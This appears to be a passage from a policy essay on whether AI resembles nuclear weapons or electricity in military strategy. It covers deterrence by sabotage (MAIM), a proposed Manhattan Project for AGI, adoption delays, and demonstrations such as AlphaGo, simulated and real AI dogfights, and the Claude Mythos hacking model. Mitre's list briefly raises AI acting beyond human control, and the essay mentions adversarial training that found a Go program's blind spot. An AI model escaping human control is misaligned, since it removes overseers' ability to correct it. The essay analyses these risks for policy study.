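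On this view, the bomb was revolutionary because it let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars between powers without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI-driven economic boom would make a country stronger in a conventional war but wouldn't necessarily help it in a crisis between nuclear powers.

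To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, or block nearly all of them in flight. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The enemy could make it harder with cheap decoys. Hacking the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to follow up with bombing or a change of government. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small warheads across the border or put them on underwater drones. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about AI finding submarines in the oceans could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

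A superintelligence might do something no human strategist has imagined, but Fearon argues that nobody can plan for AI if it might be able to do anything. He suggests limits that even a superintelligence would face. For example, it couldn't predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by privately tossing a coin. It would also struggle to reliably estimate the chance of success for a unique operation that has never been tested.

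The stronger objection is that countermeasures such as new submarines take years to build, while a few months might matter if AI accelerates research. Fearon accepts that delays could be important in conventional war. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and the United States might not be willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war than China over the island. AI could then decide who holds Taiwan even though neither country could disarm the other. That would be strategically significant, but well short of a decisive advantage. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have less protection, so it is more plausible that a lead in AI would give a decisive advantage over them.

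The history of the bomb also counts against the premise that sole possession of superintelligence would make rivals obey. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Americans had roughly fifty bombs but did not want to start another world war, so they flew in food and coal. A defender of the argument can say that fifty bombs were too few, or that another government would have been more ruthless. Still, officials who accept the premise expect more from superintelligence than the United States got from its nuclear monopoly.

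### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, made the policy proposal based most directly on the comparison. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. It also suggested multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies in defence procurement.

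Martin and Halina had listed five reasons to doubt such plans. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, physicists had already done most of the basic science. The remaining problem was difficult but clear. They had to make enough of the right uranium or plutonium and bring it together fast enough to explode. Refugees from Europe had concentrated much of the world's expertise in one country, the government was willing to spend $2 billion (about $30 billion in 2019 money), and fear of a German bomb was widespread.

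Some of these differences have shrunk. The largest American technology companies now spend far more than $30 billion every year on data centres, and many officials describe competition with China as urgent. But this private spending also weakens the case for a state project. A government could still offer faster permits for power stations, priority access to chips and tighter secrecy. It couldn't clearly define success, however, and moving the researchers into a secret laboratory would be difficult because their employers make money by selling AI to the public.

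Hendrycks and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that China would not passively accept a US project meant to dominate it. A project that large would be hard to hide and would invite sabotage or a wider conflict. Anyone who believes the first three premises has reason to worry about this, because rivals have a stronger motive to stop a bid for dominance when it looks more likely to succeed.

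### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a policy based on that motive. It was written by Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Wang, who at the time led Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They call the policy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

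Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for superintelligence because each knows that its rivals could sabotage the project. The rivals would face domination if the bid succeeded, or catastrophe if the builders lost control, so they would try to stop it, starting with spying and covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They also propose tracking advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

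Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence but differs in an important way, because it requires a government to act before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence about what is happening inside a computer. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the scheme's designers allow. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that rivals would want to stop a bid for superintelligence but finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. Bombing a data centre would cause a serious loss, but the researchers, their methods and copies of the model may survive elsewhere.

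*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protect their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack remains, which makes the situation dangerously unstable. But governments have good reasons to want that protection, because poorly guarded models are also easier to steal.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage with or without a framework, so the choice is between an improvised version and one with stabilising rules. This is a fair answer to critics who think MAIM gives governments a dangerous idea. It doesn't answer the objection about observation, because a state that can't tell when a rival is nearing the threshold may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

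Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, shares Jervis's concern with misperception. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government that wrongly thinks its nuclear forces are about to become useless might attack first. Mueller suggests hardening and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and giving rivals reasons to prefer the status quo, such as openness or shared technology. Retaliation is the least dependable of these because the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not be able to prove who did it.

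### Five problems, and a committee to study them

Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI could create several outcomes besides the one discussed above. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarised a RAND paper he had written with Joel Predd the month before.

The first problem on his list is the "wonder weapon", for instance an attack on an enemy's networks so effective that the enemy can't strike back through cyberspace. (Even then, the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.) The other four don't require a decisive weapon at all:

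- AGI could shift the balance of power gradually, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them.
- It could guide people without expertise in making dangerous malware or other weapons.
- It could act on its own, beyond human control.
- The pursuit of AGI could itself make countries less secure, as each reacts to what it thinks the other is about to have.

Mitre follows Horowitz in arguing that adoption matters more than being first to a breakthrough when power shifts gradually. If they are right, a state could win the race that Radakin described and still lose the advantage to a rival with better procurement and training. Fearon uses the same list to set priorities. He thinks the wonder weapon and the shift in power are too unlikely to justify an all-out race, and would give more attention to terrorists with AI-designed weapons, a danger the United States and China might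 cooperate to counter.

A government can't tackle these problems one at a time, because progress on one may make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a secret sprint to build a wonder weapon would alarm rivals, and publishing models to speed adoption would also give terrorists access to them.

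Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final law, reproduced by AGORA, uses the broader name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. Its other members include the second most senior officer of each service, the heads of research, intelligence and procurement, and the chief financial officer.

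Congress asked them to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. They must judge how far adversaries might get with AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and how to defend against it. They must also examine how the Pentagon's own use of AI would affect future commanders' work, how people could override it, and what money and staff it would need. The unclassified part of their report will be public.

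The law doesn't define AGI, so the committee has to decide what counts as AGI. None of the committee's tasks requires it to consider how China might react to an American push for AGI, which is the instability Mitre warned about. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, about four years before 2032, the American practitioners' median forecast for AGI.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
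|---|---|---|
| Use | Destruction and the threat of it | Almost any work with information, civilian or military |
| Control | Governments | Mostly companies, some of which publish their models |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, which also have many ordinary uses |
| Visibility of tests | An explosion leaves traces that others can detect | A company can test a model unseen inside a data centre |
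| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs its own material | A model is a file, though running it takes chips |
| First use | Hiroshima | No single event that everyone would recognise |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the materials it requires. Advanced chips are hard to make and come from very few factories, so governments can restrict them, which makes the comparison with uranium somewhat useful in practice. But a warehouse of chips may be used to stream films or serve advertisements, so finding one is less suspicious than finding a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than developing it, so controls on chips are less effective once someone has stolen or published the model.

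AI's general use also makes agreements difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that inspectors could verify limits on military AI only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, perhaps with distinct hardware, and enforce that distinction instead of the limits.

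Detection was imperfect even for nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, recalls in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters after the first Soviet test. Some senior Americans still refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over. There is no comparable physical evidence for AI, and people may accept only slowly that a system is superintelligent. Admiral Leahy doubted that the atomic bomb would go off, and Hiroshima proved him wrong. Doubts about superintelligence could reasonably last for years.

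These differences undermine the inference that one state will cross a visible finish line and shut the others out. They also undermine the hope that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, which rests on weapons that both sides can count and an attack that both would notice. The comparison better supports the inference about fear. During the Cold War each side worried that the other was about to escape retaliation, and a government could have the same worry about AI on weaker evidence. The comparison also better supports a lesson that Martin and Halina draw from the physicists in Chicago who urged that the bomb not be used as a weapon. Governments overruled them, and AI researchers who expect to decide how armed forces use their work may be overruled too.

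Radakin's idea of sheltering under an alliance applies only partly to AI. Small and medium powers can reasonably expect to depend on the few countries with the best models, as many have depended on the American nuclear guarantee. But the original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for sharing. British scientists worked on it, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the results, so Britain had to build its own bomb. A nuclear guarantee can also protect an ally for decades without anyone firing a weapon, whereas AI that finds targets or defends networks protects an ally only while it is running, and the government or company that supplies it could switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

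## Is AI comparable to electricity and the internet?

Many scholars and some officials think the comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong because AI isn't a weapon. They compare it to electricity, the combustion engine or the internet. Those technologies also changed war, arguably more than any single weapon did, but they did so over decades and through thousands of uses, most of them civilian. An official who accepts this comparison can expect AI to matter enormously without seeing a need to rush.

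### Engines rather than weapons

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) sets out the three features that most economists use to define the term. The technology keeps improving for a long time. It becomes pervasive, meaning that many industries use it for many different purposes. (Screws meet only half of that condition, since almost every industry uses them but only to fasten things.) It also has strong complementarities, meaning that most of the benefit arrives only when people change the technologies around it.

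Factory motors are the standard example of a complementarity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine ran all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz calls AI an enabler because it has no single purpose and works inside other equipment, whereas a missile exists to damage a target and a railway to carry things. An MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside as one flown remotely by a human, because only the software would differ. He also compares AI to the combustion engine because both let forces fight faster.

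If AI is an enabler, having it does not guarantee much of an advantage. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to the battleship and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for its guns. Japan and the United States turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Horowitz expects similar resistance to AI wherever it threatens somebody's status. Software that sorts drone video threatens hardly anyone, but an armed drone that lands itself on a carrier threatens pilots, and the US Navy chose instead to buy a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets.

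### Ding and Dafoe's theory

Ding and Dafoe, two political scientists then at Oxford, thought that scholars kept mentioning electricity without studying how it had changed armed forces. In their theory, a general-purpose technology changes military power in two ways. It does so directly through a very large number of military uses, some as routine as calculating a unit's budget, so no single use accounts for the total effect. It does so indirectly by making the civilian economy more productive, and so able to build more ships, aircraft and shells. The biggest effects take decades, because forces must train people, reorganise and wait for complementary inventions.

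Ding and Dafoe also expect armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in such a technology to benefit most from it. The civilian economy has many more uses for the technology than an army does, so most of the money, engineers and improvements are there. Ding and Dafoe also distinguish acquiring a technology from adopting it widely, so they wouldn't consider a navy electrified because it had acquired one dynamo (a machine that turns motion into electric current). Their prediction contradicts one of the two possibilities Horowitz described, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between the leading powers and the rest.

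The first practical dynamos for industry appeared in the early 1870s and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Some military uses came almost at once. French troops lit the Prussian lines with searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, and the British navy began firing guns electrically a few years later. But in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1919 they supplied 55 per cent, and the big productivity gains followed in the 1920s.

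The dates that Ding and Dafoe collected show how much the delay varied:

| Use of electricity | Starting point | Wide or decisive use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on British warships | Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | 1914 | 26 years |
| Central electric firing of British naval guns | Electric firing begins, early 1870s | Half the battle fleet, 1914 | About 40 years |
| Motors in American factories | Industrial dynamo, 1871 | 1919 | 48 years |
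| Radio in German military aircraft | Hertz, 1888 | 1938 | 50 years |
| Radar | Hertz, 1888 | Early 1940s | Over 50 years |

People at the time mostly expected electric weapons. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, correctly foresaw ships with complete electrical systems, yet wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in the Russo-Japanese War, which began that year. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry was still worried enough about a German death ray to ask the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about one. He thought it unlikely and worked instead on detecting aircraft by radio, which led to radar.

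Resistance inside the forces lengthened the delay. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because captains lost autonomy once headquarters could reach them at sea. Full integration required the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson.

The indirect route is harder to measure. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for surges like this. Electricity surely helped, but so did huge government orders and the many women who took factory jobs. Some economic historians also doubt that electrification raised productivity as much as is usually claimed.

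### Why Russia fell behind

Ding and Dafoe test the claim about industry by comparing Britain with Russia, which took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. The Russian armed forces tried hard to make up for this by funding research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. They were good at electric mines, and Japan sent officers to study at the Russian mine school in 1877. But they had few other skilled electricians to call on, and Russian manufacturers relied on imported transformers and measuring instruments, which the war cut off.

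At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia might have done badly simply because it was poor or its officers were conservative. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but have few uses and need only a small group of specialists. Russia nearly kept up in submarines, with 18 boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. The check is sensible but imperfect, because the submarines also depended on German engines.

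Germany fits the theory less well. It had one of the world's strongest electrical industries and still lost the contest in naval signals intelligence, partly because the Russians recovered a German codebook from a wrecked cruiser in 1914 and gave a copy to Britain. A strong industry seems nearly necessary for using a general-purpose technology well, but it doesn't protect a country from bad luck or careless procedure.

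### When would AI's effects arrive?

Ding and Dafoe measure AI's timeline from the early 2010s, when deep learning, the method behind today's models, had its first big successes. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its main effects might not appear until around the 2050s. They expect these effects to come more from intelligence, communications, cyber operations and logistics than from autonomous weapons. They concede that the delay before a new technology has its main effects may be getting shorter, and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its capacity to act autonomously.

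The date is much less firm than it sounds, because the same history can support estimates from 2031 to the 2060s. Adding the delays in the table to 2012 gives dates from 2038 to the 2060s. The choice of starting point matters even more. British warships had radio sets from 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, so radio took 14 years to go from first military use to wide use. Project Maven, the American programme for analysing drone video, began in 2017, and adding 14 years gives 2031.

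A technology can also have strategic effects early on, even if the average delay is long. Radio had been in military service for 17 years when British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the First World War, at a time when most armies had hardly electrified.

### The officers with paper notebooks

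Knighton expects AI to change defence at least as much as the internet did. He says the internet now affects every aspect of the battlefield, but recalls that at staff college in 2003, two army officers told a room of 350 people that they preferred a paper notebook to a digital one because it would still work with a bullet in it. He also recalls a similar argument in government about cloud computing as late as 2020.

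The officers were partly right about notebooks, because enemies jam and destroy networks, and forces that can't work without networks are vulnerable. But like the battleship officers of 1921, they mistook an early weakness for a lasting one.

Knighton tells the story to make his audience hurry, but it can also be used to argue against hurrying. Britain's armed forces took some 30 years to absorb the internet, and it's hard to name a war they lost because of the delay. Most of their likely enemies were absorbing it at a similar pace, and nearly every state eventually got it. The internet changed how almost everyone fights, but it is much less clear that it changed which states achieve their aims.

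Knighton also says that military headquarters have "ballooned in size" over the past 20 to 30 years. They filled up with computers over the same period. Email and shared files could have let a smaller staff do the same work, but commanders kept the old structure and added people to handle the extra information, like the factory owners who bought one big motor and kept the belts. Knighton now wants technology to do the planning with people assisting, the reverse of the current arrangement. If he succeeds, AI will have improved headquarters more than the internet did, in large part because of the reorganisation.

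### The case for slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest argument that AI will take decades to transform society. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a research breakthrough doesn't make organisations and laws adapt faster. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

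They expect progress to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods, because simple models are easier to check. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why people are cautious. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to warn a doctor who is already treating an infection.

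Counts of people who use AI can overstate how much they use it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. The Pentagon plans to give three million staff access to commercial models, but that figure gives little indication of how many will change the way they work.

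Testing imposes another limit. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their makers can improve them, which takes time and willing test subjects. Armed forces have almost no chance to test in real conditions in peacetime but can do so every day in war, so the delay ought to be much shorter for Ukraine than for Britain.

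Civilian safety rules may also be a poor guide to how armed forces act under pressure. A hospital that waits five years for a better sepsis tool loses some patients it might have saved, while a commander who waits may face an enemy who has already adopted the technology. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" is an attempt to remove the kind of limit on adoption speed that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on.

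### The forecast in 2026

The forecast of delay has had a mixed record so far. AI models have improved faster than most people expected. Knighton said in June 2026 that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, had risen from about 9 per cent to almost 60 per cent in about 18 months. He said British forces' use of AI remained small scale and partly experimental over the same period. Ding and Dafoe would predict this, since they warn against confusing rapid progress in a technology with its rapid adoption.

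Two of the factors that delayed electricity apply less to AI. Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings, whereas AI reaches most users as software, over networks and on computers they already have. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that developers can now release new abilities instantly, but think this speeds up adoption only slightly, because people still have to change how they work.

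The other difference is that AI can do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas a dynamo couldn't rewire a factory. An AI agent can convert old maintenance records into a usable format, or write the code that connects a new model to a thirty-year-old supply database. This kind of work is a large part of adoption, and it used to take teams of contractors months. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, criticised the report because Google hadn't released the code or the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks.

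Most of the remaining obstacles are ones that no agent can remove on its own. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so engineers with security clearances have to install each model on them, and someone else has to approve it. Intelligence data sits in old systems that were never meant to share it. Knighton says Britain should already be using AI to combine intelligence from many sources, but that legacy systems make this hard. Procurement is also slow, and in Washington funding for AI software has lagged behind the orders to adopt it.

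The delay in adopting AI probably differs by type of use. Planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations are done largely on computers, and armed forces could adopt AI for them within years if their leaders insisted. Uses that need new vehicles, new units or a new career path for officers may take nearly as long as electricity did, so an average delay would be a poor basis for decisions about either type.

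In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan stressed that someone who wants to do harm with AI can skip slow organisational change. A criminal group, for example, doesn't need accreditation before it uses a new system. Even the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly therefore want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences across society, rather than rely on delay for protection.

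### If AI replaces human labour

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually bring broad military, economic and political changes, but gradually and unevenly. AI could follow this pattern at first and later break it by replacing human labour in most fields. The closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution and the adoption of farming, and the change would be far more profound than the one electricity brought.

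If AI replaces labour, the argument that its effects will be delayed also weakens. Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and redesign their workplaces. If AI can do that work, it will cause less delay. Replacing labour would also change who gains, because a large supply of engineers would be worth less and a large supply of chips and power more. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

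The objection is sound, but officials can't tell from it when the gradual phase would end. Some of the old obstacles would also remain. American captains, for example, resisted radio because it threatened their authority, and cheap labour would not have changed their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the AI as Normal Technology guide that even AI that improved itself would face limits outside the software, such as laws and institutions. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself.

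### Important but not urgent

If AI eventually made a force 50 per cent more effective, in equal steps over 30 years, a country one year behind its rival would trail by less than 2 per cent of its original strength. A country 20 years behind would trail by about 33 per cent, which could decide a war. An official who expects gains like these should give AI great strategic weight but care very little about being first. An official who believes, as Radakin does, that there is a threshold that shuts out latecomers should fear the one-year gap most of all.

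On this view, there is reason to start early even though urgency is low, because the things that matter take longest to build. Fiske proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890. The United States formed one eight years later, during its war with Spain, when a vice president of General Electric raised about a thousand volunteers. In 1899 Congress merged the navy's engineers with its other officers, so every officer had to know some engineering. Fiske also complained that the men the navy trained in electricity kept leaving for civilian jobs, a problem that defence ministries with AI specialists would recognise.

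For AI, Ding and Dafoe recommend a wide base of competent engineers over a few star researchers, because most of the work is adapting general models to thousands of military tasks. Governments that accept their theory would also spend on computing, power supply and usable data, and would help civilian firms adopt AI, because the armed forces will draw on those firms later. A single crash programme, like the Manhattan Project for AGI proposed to Congress in 2024, would instead gather the best people in one place to work on one goal. It might still be worth its cost as insurance against a threshold in AI capability, but it would do little to improve routine military work such as running a supply depot.

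Smaller states can follow much of this advice, since training engineers and cleaning up data cost far less than building a frontier model. But they can't avoid depending on foreign suppliers, which hurt Russia in 1914, and the more widely they adopt foreign AI, the more they would lose if the supply stopped.

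## Which demonstrations have changed officials' judgments?

A demonstration can change an official's mind about a new technology in an afternoon, even though armed forces may need decades to absorb it. Billy Mitchell counted on this when he bombed the battleship *Ostfriesland*. AI has had several such capability demonstrations, which are tests, contests or exercises that show what a system can do before forces use it regularly.

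### A board game in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought such a win was still about ten years away. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched.

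The most important military reaction came from China, where people have long treated Go as a model of strategy. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* reports that Chinese military thinkers saw the AlphaGo match as a turning point because it suggested that a machine could analyse and plan at the level of complexity found in war, perhaps better than a commander. The armed forces held seminars about the match, and the staff department that oversees joint operations cited AlphaGo as evidence of what AI could do for command and planning. In September 2017 a Chinese program beat human teams seven to one in a national wargaming contest.

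Go is a poor model of war in some important ways. The rules never change and both players can see the whole board, whereas a commander often doesn't know where the enemy is. AlphaGo had also practised by playing itself millions of times, which a commander can't do with a campaign. Go programs also turned out to have blind spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs then available, with a tactic that a decent human player would have spotted. Researchers had discovered the tactic by training another program to find KataGo's weaknesses.

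AlphaGo probably sped up a change in Chinese strategists' thinking that had already begun. Kania found that they were studying American plans for autonomous weapons well before the match. Those plans were better evidence about future wars than a board game was, but the match drew 200 million viewers, far more people than a staff paper on American procurement would reach.

### Dogfights, simulated and real

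The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters, and the public could watch online. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against "Banger" (his call sign), an experienced F-16 pilot and graduate of the air force's weapons instructor course.

The conditions favoured Heron's program. The simulation gave it the exact position and speed of its opponent at every moment, which no real sensor does. The fights were at close range with guns only, although missiles decide most modern air combat. The program also made many head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. Banger had spent his career learning to avoid such attacks. He was also flying with a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft move.

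Three weeks later Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, called the result a resounding victory and promised a contest between real aircraft in 2024. DARPA and the air force beat that deadline with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. According to DARPA, the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights. The air force didn't publish who won.

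These flights removed some of the doubts about AlphaDogfight because they used a real aircraft, a crash would have killed people, and the software had to obey safety rules.

Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it in a mock fight against another F-16. He told the Associated Press that he would trust such a system to decide whether to launch weapons. The fight didn't test that ability, since the software faced one known aircraft and never had to tell an enemy from an airliner. The flight was mostly a way to persuade other people. It can't explain Kendall's main decision about AI, because he had already announced in March 2023 that the air force was planning for about 1,000 uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed ones.

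### How far should a demonstration move a judgment?

According to probability theory, an official should ask how much more likely a demonstration's result would be if the claim in question were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that uncrewed jets will outfight crewed ones in a real war within ten years. She then sees a test result that is three times likelier if the claim is true (60 per cent) than if it is false (20 per cent). Out of 100 possible futures, the claim is true in 20, and the result turns up in 12 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the result turns up in 16 of those. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 futures where she sees the result, which raises her estimate to about 43 per cent.

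The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, which is again about 43 per cent. In this illustrative example, a good piece of evidence should more than double her estimate, but she should still think the claim is more likely false than true.

Test rules that favour the AI system lower the ratio because they let it succeed in the test even if it would fail in a war. If the probability of the result when the claim is false is 40 per cent rather than 20 per cent, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the official should put the probability that the claim is true at 27 per cent.

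Showing only selected trials can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose a weak system has a 10 per cent chance of an impressive result in any one trial, and a strong system has a 90 per cent chance. In a single trial announced in advance, an impressive result is nine times as likely from the strong system as from the weak one. But if the maker runs ten trials and shows only the best, the weak system will produce an impressive result about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the strong one almost always will. The ratio is then only about 1.5, even if the film of the best trial is genuine.

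A demonstration's strength as evidence also depends on the claim it is used to support. The X-62A flights are very strong evidence that software can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without crashing, but weak evidence that AI will determine who controls the air over Taiwan, which also depends on jamming, missiles, the number of jets each side can afford and whether commanders will use them. An official impressed by a demonstration can easily treat strong evidence for the first claim as strong evidence for the second.

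Several demonstrations together can justify a large change of mind, provided they don't share the same flaw. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise the official's estimate from 20 per cent to 69 per cent. Two simulated dogfights under the same generous rules would not justify that increase, because they share a flaw.

### What Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model was too good at hacking for general release. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* summarises the company's report. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, 99 per cent of which were still unfixed on the day of the announcement. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model for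 a way into a system in the evening and have a working one by morning. Mythos could also combine several flaws to take control of a whole system.

Anthropic sells AI models and chose which results to publish, but its claims about software flaws are unusually easy to check because the software's owner can see whether a flaw is there. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 40 companies and other organisations to repair their own software, and later expanded the group to about 150. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, about 50 of these companies found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. These results would be hard to explain if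 the model were not very good at finding flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute notes that its simulations had nobody trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, progress was faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full simulated attack, so the ability wasn't confined to one company.

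### What the agencies did

American agencies wanted Mythos even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by late April the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was already using the model. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly trying it too. CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, had been briefed by Anthropic but did not get access until June.

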